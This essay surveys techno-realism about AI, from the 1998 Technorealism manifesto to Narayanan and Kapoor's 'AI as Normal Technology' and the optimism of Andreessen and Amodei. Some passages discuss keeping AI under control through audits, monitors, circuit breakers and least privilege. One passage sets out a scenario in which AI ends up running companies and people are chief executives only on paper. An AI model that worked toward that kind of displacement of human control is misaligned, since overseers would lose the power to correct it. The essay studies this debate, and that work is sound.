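# Techno-realism about AI: what it holds and what evidence should change it

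## What techno-realism means and where it comes from

Techno-realism about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI is a powerful technology whose effects, good and bad, come through adoption and institutions and usually take years or decades to arrive. Its two rivals are better known. Techno-optimists hold that technology plays a key part in making good outcomes prevail over bad ones. Techno-pessimists expect a technology to do serious harm on balance, whether through present abuses or a future catastrophe. The word "techno-realism" is older than the current argument about AI. People use it to mean different things, and many who hold the view never use the word.

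### The manifesto of March 1998

In March 1998 twelve writers and critics, most of them in New York or San Francisco, published a short statement called "Technorealism" on the web. Most were journalists who covered the internet. Steven Johnson and Stefanie Syman, for example, had founded the web magazine FEED. David Bennahum (1998), another of the twelve, sent the full text to the mailing list nettime on 12 March.

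The signers complained that pundits and "self-appointed visionaries" had reduced a complicated subject to tales of doom or elation. They answered "both" when asked whether to welcome the new technologies or fear them. They wanted to "expand the fertile middle ground between techno-utopianism and neo-Luddism". Techno-utopianism is the belief that technology will bring about a near-perfect society, and neo-Luddism is the modern hostility to machines, named after the English textile workers who smashed them in the 1810s.

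This position rested on the signers' belief that the changes of the 1990s, though important and powerful, continued earlier waves of change. Their examples were the car, the television and the telephone, "not just the devices but the institutions they became". Roads, suburbs, insurance and traffic law grew up around the car, for instance, and much of its benefit and harm came through them. The signers expected the same mixture from the internet, along with surprises that people would have to handle through "thoughtful design and appropriate use".

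Eight principles followed:

1. Technologies are not neutral. Every tool favours some kinds of behaviour over others, whether or not its designers meant it to.
2. The internet is revolutionary but not utopian. As more people go online, it comes to resemble society at large.
3. Government has an important role on the "electronic frontier". Privacy and technical standards matter too much to leave to the market alone.
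4. Information is not knowledge, and computers should never replace human judgment, however advanced they become.
5. Wiring the schools will not save them, because poor funding and large classes have almost nothing to do with technology.
6. Information "wants to be protected", so legislators should update copyright and not scrap it.
7. The public owns the airwaves and should benefit from their use.
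8. Understanding technology is part of being a citizen, since software now affects people's lives as much as laws do.

Most of these are statements of value or policy. The forecasts among them are loose, and almost any outcome would satisfy the prediction of "mixed blessings." The subject was also narrower than the name suggests. World Wide Words' *Technorealist*, a dictionary-style note on the new word, pointed out that the group seemed concerned only with telecommunications, particularly the internet. Anyone who applies the word to AI therefore has to argue that AI continues the earlier waves, a case the signers never made.

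Critics found the statement obvious and self-important. Harvard Law School's internet research centre, the Berkman Center, kept a list of press coverage that includes the headlines "Glorifying The Obvious" in Newsweek and "Way-New Technopomposity" at Hotwired. The columnist Angela Gunn (1998) called the statement a pompous version of the talk you give "your mom's bridge club" on why the internet isn't evil, and added that many of its authors had been hyping the Net as world-changing only a year or two before. Todd Lappin, an editor at Wired, complained of a "major 'duh' factor".

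Johnson answered that this "was exactly the point". As Gary Chapman reported in his Los Angeles Times column *Treatise of the Plugged In Is Disconnected From Ordinary People*, Johnson wanted to give common wisdom a name, so that people could say they took "a more technorealist position" on something. Chapman signed the statement too, but thought it left out perhaps the most important subject, technology's part in rising inequality. Another signer, Douglas Rushkoff (1998), wrote in *Technorealism* that technology enthusiasts heard a plan to curb it, while opponents heard an excuse to push more of it into schools. The introduction to one reprint, *Technorealism get real*, praised the statement's "public-interest pragmatism" and claimed that a silent majority shared its outlook.

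In reply, Johnson conceded that the content was not new. The Berkman Center's *Conference on Technorealism* (1998), held a week after the post to nettime, gives some evidence both ways on whether it was useful. The centre's director, Jonathan Zittrain, pressed the signers on how libel law should treat someone who publishes a newsletter alone, and Bennahum suggested something like a small claims court. The principles had not produced this policy. When Zittrain asked whether technorealism had helped with the answer, a panellist replied, "It's common sense."

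But Johnson made a better defence at the same event, arguing that defining a centre also pushes some arguments out of it. If everyone accepts that government has some role online, people can stop debating whether it has one and start debating what it should be, much as few people now argue over whether to have an income tax at all. Defining a centre does have this effect, even without new ideas, but it also means that calling a view techno-realist is partly a way of arguing for it.

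### Later uses of the word

In philosophy, the word has come to cover a claim about human nature. *The Post-Dystopian Technorealism of Ted Chiang* (Hughes and Eisikovits, 2022) looks for a third way between a tradition of optimism about technology that goes back to Descartes and a tradition of pessimism that goes back to Rousseau, and finds it in the short stories of the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. One of these, "The Truth of Fact, the Truth of Feeling", pairs a story about Remem, a product that gives people total video recall of their past, with one about a young man in a tribal community who learns to read and write. Chiang's plots often open with a dark view of a technology, which softens as its benefits become clear. From two such stories, Hughes and Eisikovits draw three features of Chiang's realism: technology can teach people about themselves as well as erode their skills, it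 can comfort as well as alienate, and it often leaves people much as they were, with new ways to act on old tendencies.

The last of these claims, that inventions don't change human nature, is the boldest, and a realist about AI need not accept it. It is in slight tension with the view of the manifesto's signers that every tool gives its users a particular way of seeing the world. Chiang's view of where the danger lies applies more readily to AI. Hughes and Eisikovits quote an interview in which he said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it.

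Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, gives the word a similar economic meaning. Vardi (2026), *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, argues that AI will serve the common good only if the industry's incentives change. In Avi Blizovsky (2026), *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a Hebrew-language interview for the Israeli science site Hayadan, Vardi expects AI to have a much greater effect than the internet, but also fears an investment bubble whose bursting would do serious economic damage. Vardi reconciles the two with Amara's law, which says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The dot-com bubble burst, for example, but the internet still changed commerce and daily life.

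Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024) defend a similar outlook, which they call "sociotechnical pragmatism", in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*. They describe two dominant stories about AI and consider both more incomplete than wrong. "Sociotechnical dogmatism" treats better technology as the cure for society's imperfections, while "sociotechnical skepticism" dwells on technology's harms and its inability to fix social problems. A pragmatist judges an AI system against a specific goal and the realistic alternative. For a program that helps decide who gets a welfare benefit, the alternative is usually a bureaucracy with fixed categories and biases of its own, so we learn little by comparing the program with an ideal, fair-minded human. On this view, it makes no sense to oppose AI "on principle" or to praise it as such.

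Watson and colleagues acknowledge that if a technology can bring both benefits and harms, it follows only that some proportionate oversight is reasonable, which leaves the form of that oversight open. Zittrain's panel had run into the same difficulty. Dave Karpf, a historian of technology debates, prefers "technological pragmatism." In *On technological optimism and technological pragmatism*, he draws on the scholar James Carey's view that nothing guarantees things will turn out well and that all social change has downsides.

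The name has other uses too. Agar and Whatley's *The Techno-Realist Manifesto* criticises the habit of treating whatever experts can imagine as nearly within reach. Some scholars of international relations use "techno-realism" for a branch of political realism that treats technology chiefly as a means of power between states. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) opposes "AI realism", which it uses to mean a promoted picture of AI as democratic, personalised and efficient. That picture is closer to advertising than to sober assessment, and it hides people's lack of control over their data and the human labour behind the machines.

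### What "transformative" means

Much of the dispute over AI is about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Some authors also require a minimum rate of economic growth, typically world output growing by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate.

These two versions are not equivalent, because a growth threshold requires speed as well as size. The Industrial Revolution took generations, and no economy that went through it grew at anything like 20% a year. Someone can therefore consistently expect AI to matter as much as steam power did and still deny that it will be transformative in the growth sense. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, use the word more loosely still and count electricity and the internet as both transformative and "normal". People who disagree about whether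 AI will be "transformative" should probably first check that they mean the same thing by the word.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, sort the participants by their answer to this question. "Transformationalists" expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks, to change society profoundly. "Skeptics" doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. In each camp, people who hold the strong form of the view think it nearly certain, and those who hold the weak form think it likely. Fisher and Severini argue that much of the disagreement is about how technology has changed in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict such change, so expertise in computer science does not settle it.

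They also argue that whether AGI transforms society is "analytically prior" to whether it helps or harms. That seems right for AGI, since hopes of abundance and fears of extinction both assume an enormous effect. It is less true of AI in general. A biased health-screening algorithm can harm many patients without transforming society, and people can debate that harm even if they disagree completely about AGI.

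### Three questions under one label

Optimism, pessimism and realism about AI each combine answers to three questions. How large will AI's effects be, and how fast will they come? Will they be good or bad on balance? Does that depend on the technology itself, or on the laws, incentives and habits of the people who build and use it?

People can agree on one of these questions and disagree on another. The investor Marc Andreessen and the signatories of the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI agree that AI will matter enormously, but disagree about whether that is good news. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is a self-described optimist who expects "radically transformative technology" to make the future much brighter. But in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) insists that the direction of technology matters as well as its magnitude, and that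 maximising profit will not automatically find the right directions. His view of what decides the outcome is close to Vardi's.

Critics of optimism divide along similar lines. Watson and colleagues list four premises that an optimist needs, including that the balance of facts and values is positive and that technology plays a crucial role in making it so. Kate Crawford, who has traced the mining and data labour behind AI systems, disputes the first of these but grants that the systems are powerful. Meredith Broussard disputes the second, arguing that human problems are not all material, so better machines will not solve them all. One can accept either criticism and reject the other.

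Techno-realism holds that AI will have large effects, both good and bad, and that these will spread at about the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. It also holds that the balance of good and bad will depend mostly on institutions and incentives. Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. For example, AI might spread far faster than electricity did while laws and incentives still determined who gained from it.

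Realism is therefore not the midpoint between hope and fear. Someone who thinks superhuman AI will arrive within a few years and gives even odds of paradise or extinction sits exactly in the middle of a scale from good to bad, but shares almost none of the realist view. Watson and colleagues make a related point about researchers who want to slow AI down because they expect it to become too powerful. These researchers share the enthusiasts' assumptions about what AI can do and some of the sceptics' conclusions about how to respond, so they cannot be placed on a single scale.

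A midpoint also moves whenever someone takes a more extreme position at one end, even though the technology hasn't changed. Writers who consider themselves moderate may not seem so to others. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues place their proposals between a laissez-faire attitude and government overregulation, but Vardi calls their article deeply techno-optimistic. The signers of 1998 said they could be "passionately optimistic" about some technologies and disdainful of others, so they were not asking for moderation about everything.

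Calling a view realistic doesn't support it, because whether it is realistic is the point in dispute. Nearly everyone believes their own expectations are realistic, including people who expect extinction. Labels of temperament don't support a view either. Fisher and Severini note that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has warned of extinction, attributed the split between utopians and pessimists to disposition and mood, and his own worry to being "mildly depressed". Temperament may explain why a person holds a belief, but it has no bearing on whether the belief is true.

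A better use of the word came up at the Harvard conference. Brooke Shelby Biggs, one of the signers, complained that quoting a Luddite and a techno-utopian does not make a story balanced, and said reporters had to analyse the data. The panel's example was a study by Marty Rimm, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, that purported to show pornography everywhere on the internet and became the basis of an alarming Time magazine article. Members of an online forum called the Well discredited the study by looking into who Rimm was and where the data came from. Steve Silberman, another signer, thought this was very much in the spirit of technorealism, although it happened before the word existed. Someone who works that way could reject the realist view of AI if the data on adoption and growth contradicted it.

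## The techno-realist case about AI

The fullest statement of the realist view of AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, wrote it with Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject the view of AI as something like a new species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent, and argue that this view underlies both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

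Narayanan and Kapoor fit the description of techno-realists, but they call their view "normal technology", and the realist label comes mostly from other people. Singh and Kapoor (2025) discuss the essay in *Beyond Superintelligence*, a podcast episode from the think tank Carnegie India with the subtitle "A Realist's Guide to AI". Narayanan described himself to Fortune as an optimist, and the digital rights group EFF introduced him on its podcast as a techno-optimist, though "NOT the venture capitalist kind". He also insists that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics.

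### A description, a prediction and a prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things by "AI is normal technology". They describe the AI of 2025 as a tool. They predict that AI's economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, even if it becomes far more capable. Finally, they prescribe treating AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, which they say requires neither drastic policies nor a scientific breakthrough. The prediction is their median guess, and they put no probabilities on it. They also leave out military AI, which is a large omission from an argument about control.

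The prescription depends on an argument about power. Narayanan and Kapoor think "intelligence" is too vague a word to reason with, so they ask how much a technology increases someone's ability to change their surroundings. Better knowledge and tools let modern people alter the planet's climate, though they are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, who could not. If AI is another such tool, the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. In chess, people add almost nothing because fast calculation decides the game, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that few real tasks are like chess. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

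If that is right, familiar engineering methods should do much to keep AI under control. Auditors can examine a system before deployment, monitors can watch it in use, and circuit breakers can stop it when it crosses a safety threshold. Under the principle of "least privilege", operators give a system only the access its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb shocks and limit damage, and they oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands. A reviewer for the legal scholarship journal Jotwell considered this the more important part of the argument for lawyers, because it implies that new safety laws aimed at AGI would be premature.

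### From a method to a changed economy

The prediction depends on a chain of steps between a new AI method and a change in the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor adapt this chain from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference illustrate the steps with software. First, researchers invent a method, in this case the large language model (LLM), which learns from huge amounts of writing how to produce text. Companies then turn the method into a product, such as an editor that writes code. Next, early adopters use the editor to make simple apps for themselves. People and organisations adapt more deeply only after that, for example by tailoring software to each user.

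Progress in methods can slow down for lack of computing power or money, or because researchers crowd around fashionable ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an analysis by Johan Chu and James Evans of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. After two years of very fast gains in AI capabilities, this is the least convincing step in their argument. But their conclusion doesn't depend on it. They say their argument would still apply no matter how much progress in methods sped up.

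The next step, turning methods into applications, takes much more work in some domains than in others. LLMs have made it almost trivial to build a translation app, because the general method already handles nearly all of the task. Social media recommendation systems also use general methods, but they still depend on something like a million lines of other code. In medicine or law, much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, so developers can't simply download it.

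After a product exists, people still have to change their habits to use it. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, had been available for most of a year when its chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed how few people used them. According to O'Reilly, the technology publisher, less than 1% of free ChatGPT users and less than 7% of paying ones used them each day. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing the model automatically. That design change removed much of what had looked like a barrier of habit, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically.

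Organisations are harder to change than individual habits. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone can see the drawbacks. Even where staff adopt AI eagerly, the task it speeds up may not be the bottleneck. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that the engineers can answer for. He estimates that writing and debugging make up only about a third of the work.

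Even if AI made coding instantaneous, the other two-thirds of the time spent on a project would remain, so an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as many projects. This limit assumes that the other work takes as long as before. If AI also took over half of that work, the limit would double to three times as many projects. Narayanan says AI isn't shortening the other work and may even be lengthening it.

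### Why practice sets the pace

According to the speed limit argument, better methods take time to become reliable products. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human, and losing those games harmed no one. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave engineers better data for the next version. But that took over two decades because the cars could hurt people, so safety limited how far engineers could expand the driving conditions with each version.

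In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra debate how far this applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text. Cotra studies risks from advanced AI and thinks they could emerge with little warning. Narayanan says agents can learn to handle unusual cases, so programmers won't always have to write special rules for them, but agents will often have to learn by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Developers must therefore wait for the data to accumulate and find people willing to put up with the mistakes.

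Booking travel is an example they both use. If a company asks an agent to arrange an employee's trip to a conference, searching for flights is fairly safe, since a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds. Buying the ticket is riskier, because the agent might choose the wrong one of a city's two airports or enter a name that doesn't match the passport, and the airline might refuse a refund.

When an AI agent books business travel, its common mistakes show up early in testing, but rare ones do not. If a failure happens once in 1,000 bookings, the agent needs about 10,000 bookings to encounter it ten times, and someone has to pay for the real mistakes. Practising on a simulated booking site would be cheaper, but the site would contain only the problems its designers had thought of. Companies also have their own rules, some of which may be unwritten, such as a second approval for one department's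 trips, so an agent has to learn them again at each company.

Narayanan's group at Princeton has tried to measure the resulting gap between ability and reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which makes it close to useless without supervision. Both agents would get the same score on the usual tests. Narayanan reported in the keynote that models released by three leading companies over about two years became much more accurate, but gained only five or ten percentage points on the group's reliability measures.

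Cotra's main objection is that agents might learn most of what they need from games, code and simulations, gaining a general skill at handling new situations that they would then apply to travel booking. Narayanan agreed that this would count heavily against the speed limit. He also said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. At the time, he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would achieve this.

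This is probably the most doubtful premise. A new employee at a travel desk does not need 10,000 bookings to become dependable, because they already know what a passport is for and they ask when something looks odd. If AI systems can acquire similar general competence from practice that is easy to get, they will only have to learn the local details on the job. Copies of an agent can also pool what they learn, which employees at different companies can't easily do, although privacy rules and commercial secrecy would limit the sharing. Narayanan's argument depends on the local part of the learning, which is hard to get, staying large as AI improves.

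### What happened in the factories

Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity as a historical precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in 1882, but electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) report that total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the acceleration.

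The delay came from how factories worked. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts that owners at first kept this system and just replaced the steam engine with a dynamo. Later, in an arrangement called "group drive", each electric motor turned a shaft for a group of machines.

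The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and altering one department no longer meant shutting down the whole plant. Owners still had a sensible reason to wait, because their old factories worked and scrapping them would not have paid. A company that hands out a chatbot but leaves everyone's job as it was is like a factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

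Reorganisation explains only part of the delay. David and Wright also point to the price of electricity, which fell substantially once large regional utilities replaced small generators, and to the end of mass European immigration. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Cheap power and expensive labour gave owners reasons to rebuild that they had lacked in 1900. Many more Americans were also finishing high school, and employers wanted workers who could learn new routines. Britain also electrified its factories but had less suitable schooling, and its productivity growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937.

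Britain's experience also suggests that the delay can be shorter for later adopters. Britain began electrifying its factories later than the United States, but they were about as electrified by the end of the 1930s, because a follower can avoid the pioneer's mistakes. Companies that adopt AI later might likewise copy the first few that reorganise successfully.

There are other reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. People can use it on computers they already own, so most companies don't have to rebuild their workplaces. AI can also help with the reorganization itself by rewriting software and drafting new procedures, which a dynamo could not do. A realist can reply that the slow part is getting people to agree on who does what and who answers for mistakes, which they still have to do.

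David and Wright were writing about computers, whose benefits also seemed late. They thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge was bound to come or that computers would spread along the same curve. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David stresses that such transitions are contingent and depend on the path they take. The factories show that a long delay is possible and why one might occur, but expecting AI to take decades because electricity did is the kind of inference David and Wright cautioned against.

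### Horizon bias

The philosopher Nicholas Agar and the writer Stuart Whatley use the realist label, and they offer a psychological reason for distrusting forecasts of faster progress. *The Techno-Realist Manifesto* criticises what they call "horizon bias", the habit of assuming that what experts can picture is close at hand. They introduced the idea in an earlier book, *How to Think about Progress* (Agar, Whatley and Weijers, 2024).

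They trace the bias to two sources. People remember successes, such as the moon landing and the eradication of smallpox, and forget the technologies that never delivered. The later steps towards a distant goal also look easy because nobody yet knows what they involve. For example, it is easy to say that carbon capture only needs more research to become cheap when the necessary discoveries are still unknown. Experts are especially prone to this because they can picture a route to the goal, and some have something to sell.

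In the UnHerd article *Will Big AI save the world?*, Whatley and Agar (2025) apply the idea to AI. They criticize, among other things, the Trump administration's plan to replace tens of thousands of federal employees and contractors with AI. They argue that a model able to outperform civil servants at any cognitive task would be something like AGI, which Altman had long insisted could be reached by adding data and computing power.

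After 2026, the diagnosis of horizon bias fits some claims about AI much better than others, and it fits claims about mathematics badly. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and AI systems went on to solve more famous problems that autumn. Someone who predicted this in 2024 would have looked like a clear case of horizon bias, but would have been right. In his July keynote, Narayanan still treated the Erdős problems as possible exceptions in a narrow field and thought LLMs were nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science. That judgement is now much harder to defend, at least for mathematics.

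Agar and Whatley defend their position by arguing that bidding on a mansion the same day you buy a lottery ticket is imprudent even if you win. This argument works well enough for a single surprise. But a person who keeps winning has evidence that the odds are better than they seemed, and AI has repeatedly passed milestones that looked distant.

The bias is more plausible for forecasts about society. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, wrote the 2021 essay "What 2026 looks like". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call the essay's predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that those about social effects were mostly not even in the right direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. A proof is finished once it has been checked, which a computer can often do, but a cancer drug still has to go through clinical trials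 that often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. So forecasters are most likely to skip the step from what AI can do to what happens as a result. Even there, a critic has to say which step will be slow.

### The thesis in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide in September 2025, partly because many readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant or predictable. They restated their thesis as the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that the many steps between developing a capability and deploying it give society many chances to intervene. Many of the limits on AI come from laws, trials and other people's decisions, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They regard the thesis as a weak claim, close to a tautology for anyone who shares their view of technology.

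They applied it evenly, holding that neither a poor model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for the thesis. When interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, they told the new converts that they had probably misunderstood it. This is consistent, but it means that evidence can count against them mainly through the timing of AI's effects. They were fairly concrete about that timing in the near future and vague about it after that. When the AI 2027 group asked what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025, and they declined to describe 2035 or 2045.

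The thesis combines an economic argument and a safety argument, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that someone can accept either one and reject the other. The economic argument is that better AI won't remove the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first making its goals match their own, and that such control isn't especially hard to achieve. Many of the business readers who found the essay persuasive seem to have had the economic argument in mind.

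The biggest shift concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In 2025 Narayanan told O'Reilly that he did not expect its arrival to be an exception to the usual pattern, though according to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if it happened. When he spoke in Seoul on 9 July 2026, he moved the exception into his opening summary, saying the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there was a future discontinuity, such as one through recursive self-improvement.

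He had not changed sides. In the same talk, he argued that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are four different things, and that achieving one does not automatically bring the others. In his view, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He expected AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people dealt with the barriers outside the laboratory.

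Still, the exception limits the thesis to a world without a discontinuity. Many people who expect a sudden change would accept its description of that world, but they doubt that we will stay in it for long. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces of writing he has seen about AI, then immediately asks what happens if it is wrong, pointing to the same possibility of AI that improves itself.

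### Is "normal" the right word?

The word "normal" has drawn much criticism. The 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a better case by using Narayanan's own forecasts. He seems to expect chief executives to hand most or all of their big decisions to AI. To make those decisions well, AI would need something like human flexibility of thought. The post suggests that if machines take over the work of the brain, even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison.

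Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in the guide that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but wrote that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as a special case. They use "normal" to mean that AI's effects depend on the same things as the effects of earlier technologies. A very large change can be normal in this sense, so the size of the change doesn't refute them.

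The harder question is whether people would stay in charge. In the debate with Narayanan, Cotra described a world where humans are chief executives only on paper and must let AI decide everything, because every competitor does the same. Narayanan replied that we were "definitely headed for that world", gradually and over decades, and that he was not sure it was a safety risk. He compared it to the internet, which no company today could compete without. But companies that depend on the internet still choose their own strategy, while managers in Cotra's world could not overrule their AI without falling behind competitors.

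By July 2026 he sounded more worried. He said a future in which AI owns and runs companies, and hires and fires people, would be "already dystopian" whether or not the AI had good goals. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a human who defers to an AI still has the legal power to stop. But if competition punishes every manager who uses that power, the difference may matter very little in practice.

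Narayanan prefers to compare the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator. The crane does the heavy lifting, and the person remains in control. The comparison suits a machine that can lift a load but can't decide where it should go. The operator's job is safe because the crane can't work without one. An AI that could also choose the load and the destination would not need an operator in the same way, and people would keep control only if laws and companies required it. Narayanan accepts that keeping people in control will take policy and politics. In the guide, he and Kapoor call their thesis "as much a prescription as a prediction", but in a world where AI does most of the thinking, calling it "normal" is mainly a prescription.

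## How optimists and pessimists about AI differ from realists

Narayanan and Kapoor reject forecasts of a golden age and forecasts of catastrophe. Both usually assume that AI will soon be extremely powerful. Some pessimists don't make this assumption but think today's AI already does more harm than good, and they distrust the realists too.

### Growth and the cost of delay

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) makes the boldest case for optimism. Andreessen thinks everything good depends on economic growth, which can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He argues that only technology can keep growth going forever, because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited. AI is especially important to this argument because intelligence helps people invent everything else. Andreessen expects an "intelligence takeoff",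 and he wants cheap intelligence and cheap energy to reinforce each other until physical goods cost no more than pencils.

Andreessen's best argument is that if AI could prevent car crashes and pandemics, people will die while they wait for it, and few will notice because nobody can name the victims. His main example of such a loss is nuclear power. In 1973 Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, and Andreessen blames excessive precaution for the country's failure to build them. He goes too far when he calls deaths from delay "a form of murder", because a delay can also save lives if the product turns out to be dangerous.

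He is less convincing on who gains. The manifesto cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, which leaves 98% for everyone else. But the finding doesn't measure how people share the 98%, or how much a technology harms those who never chose to use it.

Andreessen's argument about jobs relies on comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary should still hire one, because typing takes time away from her legal work. The blogger theahura (2026) objects in *AI is not a normal technology* that people found new jobs when earlier machines took over old ones, but an AI that outperformed people at everything could take the new jobs too. Comparative advantage only partly answers this objection. The lawyer needs a secretary because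 her hours are limited, but a company may be able to run another copy of an AI. If it can do so for less than a person needs to live on, people may still find work, but not at wages that would support them.

Andreessen relies on an institution as well as on technology, because he expects free markets to reward useful inventions. But he says a campaign to demoralise society has used names such as "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", so he leaves little room for the audits and monitoring that Narayanan and Kapoor want.

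### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, takes the realists' objections more seriously in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines the five to ten years after someone builds "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He means millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

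He rejects the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days. Cells grow at a fixed speed, physicists lack data that only a bigger particle accelerator could provide, and laws and habits change slowly. He therefore asks how much extra intelligence would help with each task, just as an air force short of planes would gain little from more pilots. He thinks these limits would hold the AI back a great deal at first, but that over time it would get around many of them, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace slow experiments on animals.

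Amodei's main example is medicine. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in biology. Scientists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. To Amodei, this suggests a shortage of insight more than of money or data. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to be done one after another.

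A realist will point to clinical trials, which can take a decade or more. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect a benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. His reply is a good one to anyone who assumes trials must take ten years, but it depends on AI finding drugs with much larger effects. The vaccines were also approved during an emergency, which gave governments unusual reasons to hurry.

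Amodei is less sure about areas outside medicine. He calls 20% annual growth in poor countries a dream scenario, and he sees "no strong reason" to think AI will favour democracy, since it also helps dictators with propaganda and surveillance. He therefore agrees with realists that institutions will decide much of the outcome, but he expects them to have years to respond, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades.

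### What an optimist has to show

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that optimists must show that the good outweighs the bad, now or in the future. Showing that technology improves things isn't enough, because a world can improve and still be mostly bad.

Watson and colleagues also list four premises that an argument for optimism needs. The argument states the facts, present or future, and the values by which to judge them. It then claims that the good outweighs the bad by those values and that technology plays a key role in this. In Amodei's essay, for example, the facts are mostly forecasts of cures and growth, and the values include health and freedom.

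Danaher considers five objections, two of which concern values. The first is that people disagree about what makes a life good, so a critic may prefer a simple life to a rich one. Optimists can answer by showing improvement on many measures at once, as the psychologist Steven Pinker does with measures such as life expectancy, poverty and disease. The second, from Nicholas Agar, is that people get used to improvements and soon want more. Danaher thinks this may be true of happiness, but not of a longer life or an escape from poverty.

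Another objection is that growth will exhaust the resources it depends on. Optimists reply that production is becoming less wasteful. For example, an aluminium drinks can weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011. But total use of aluminium can still rise if people buy many more cans.

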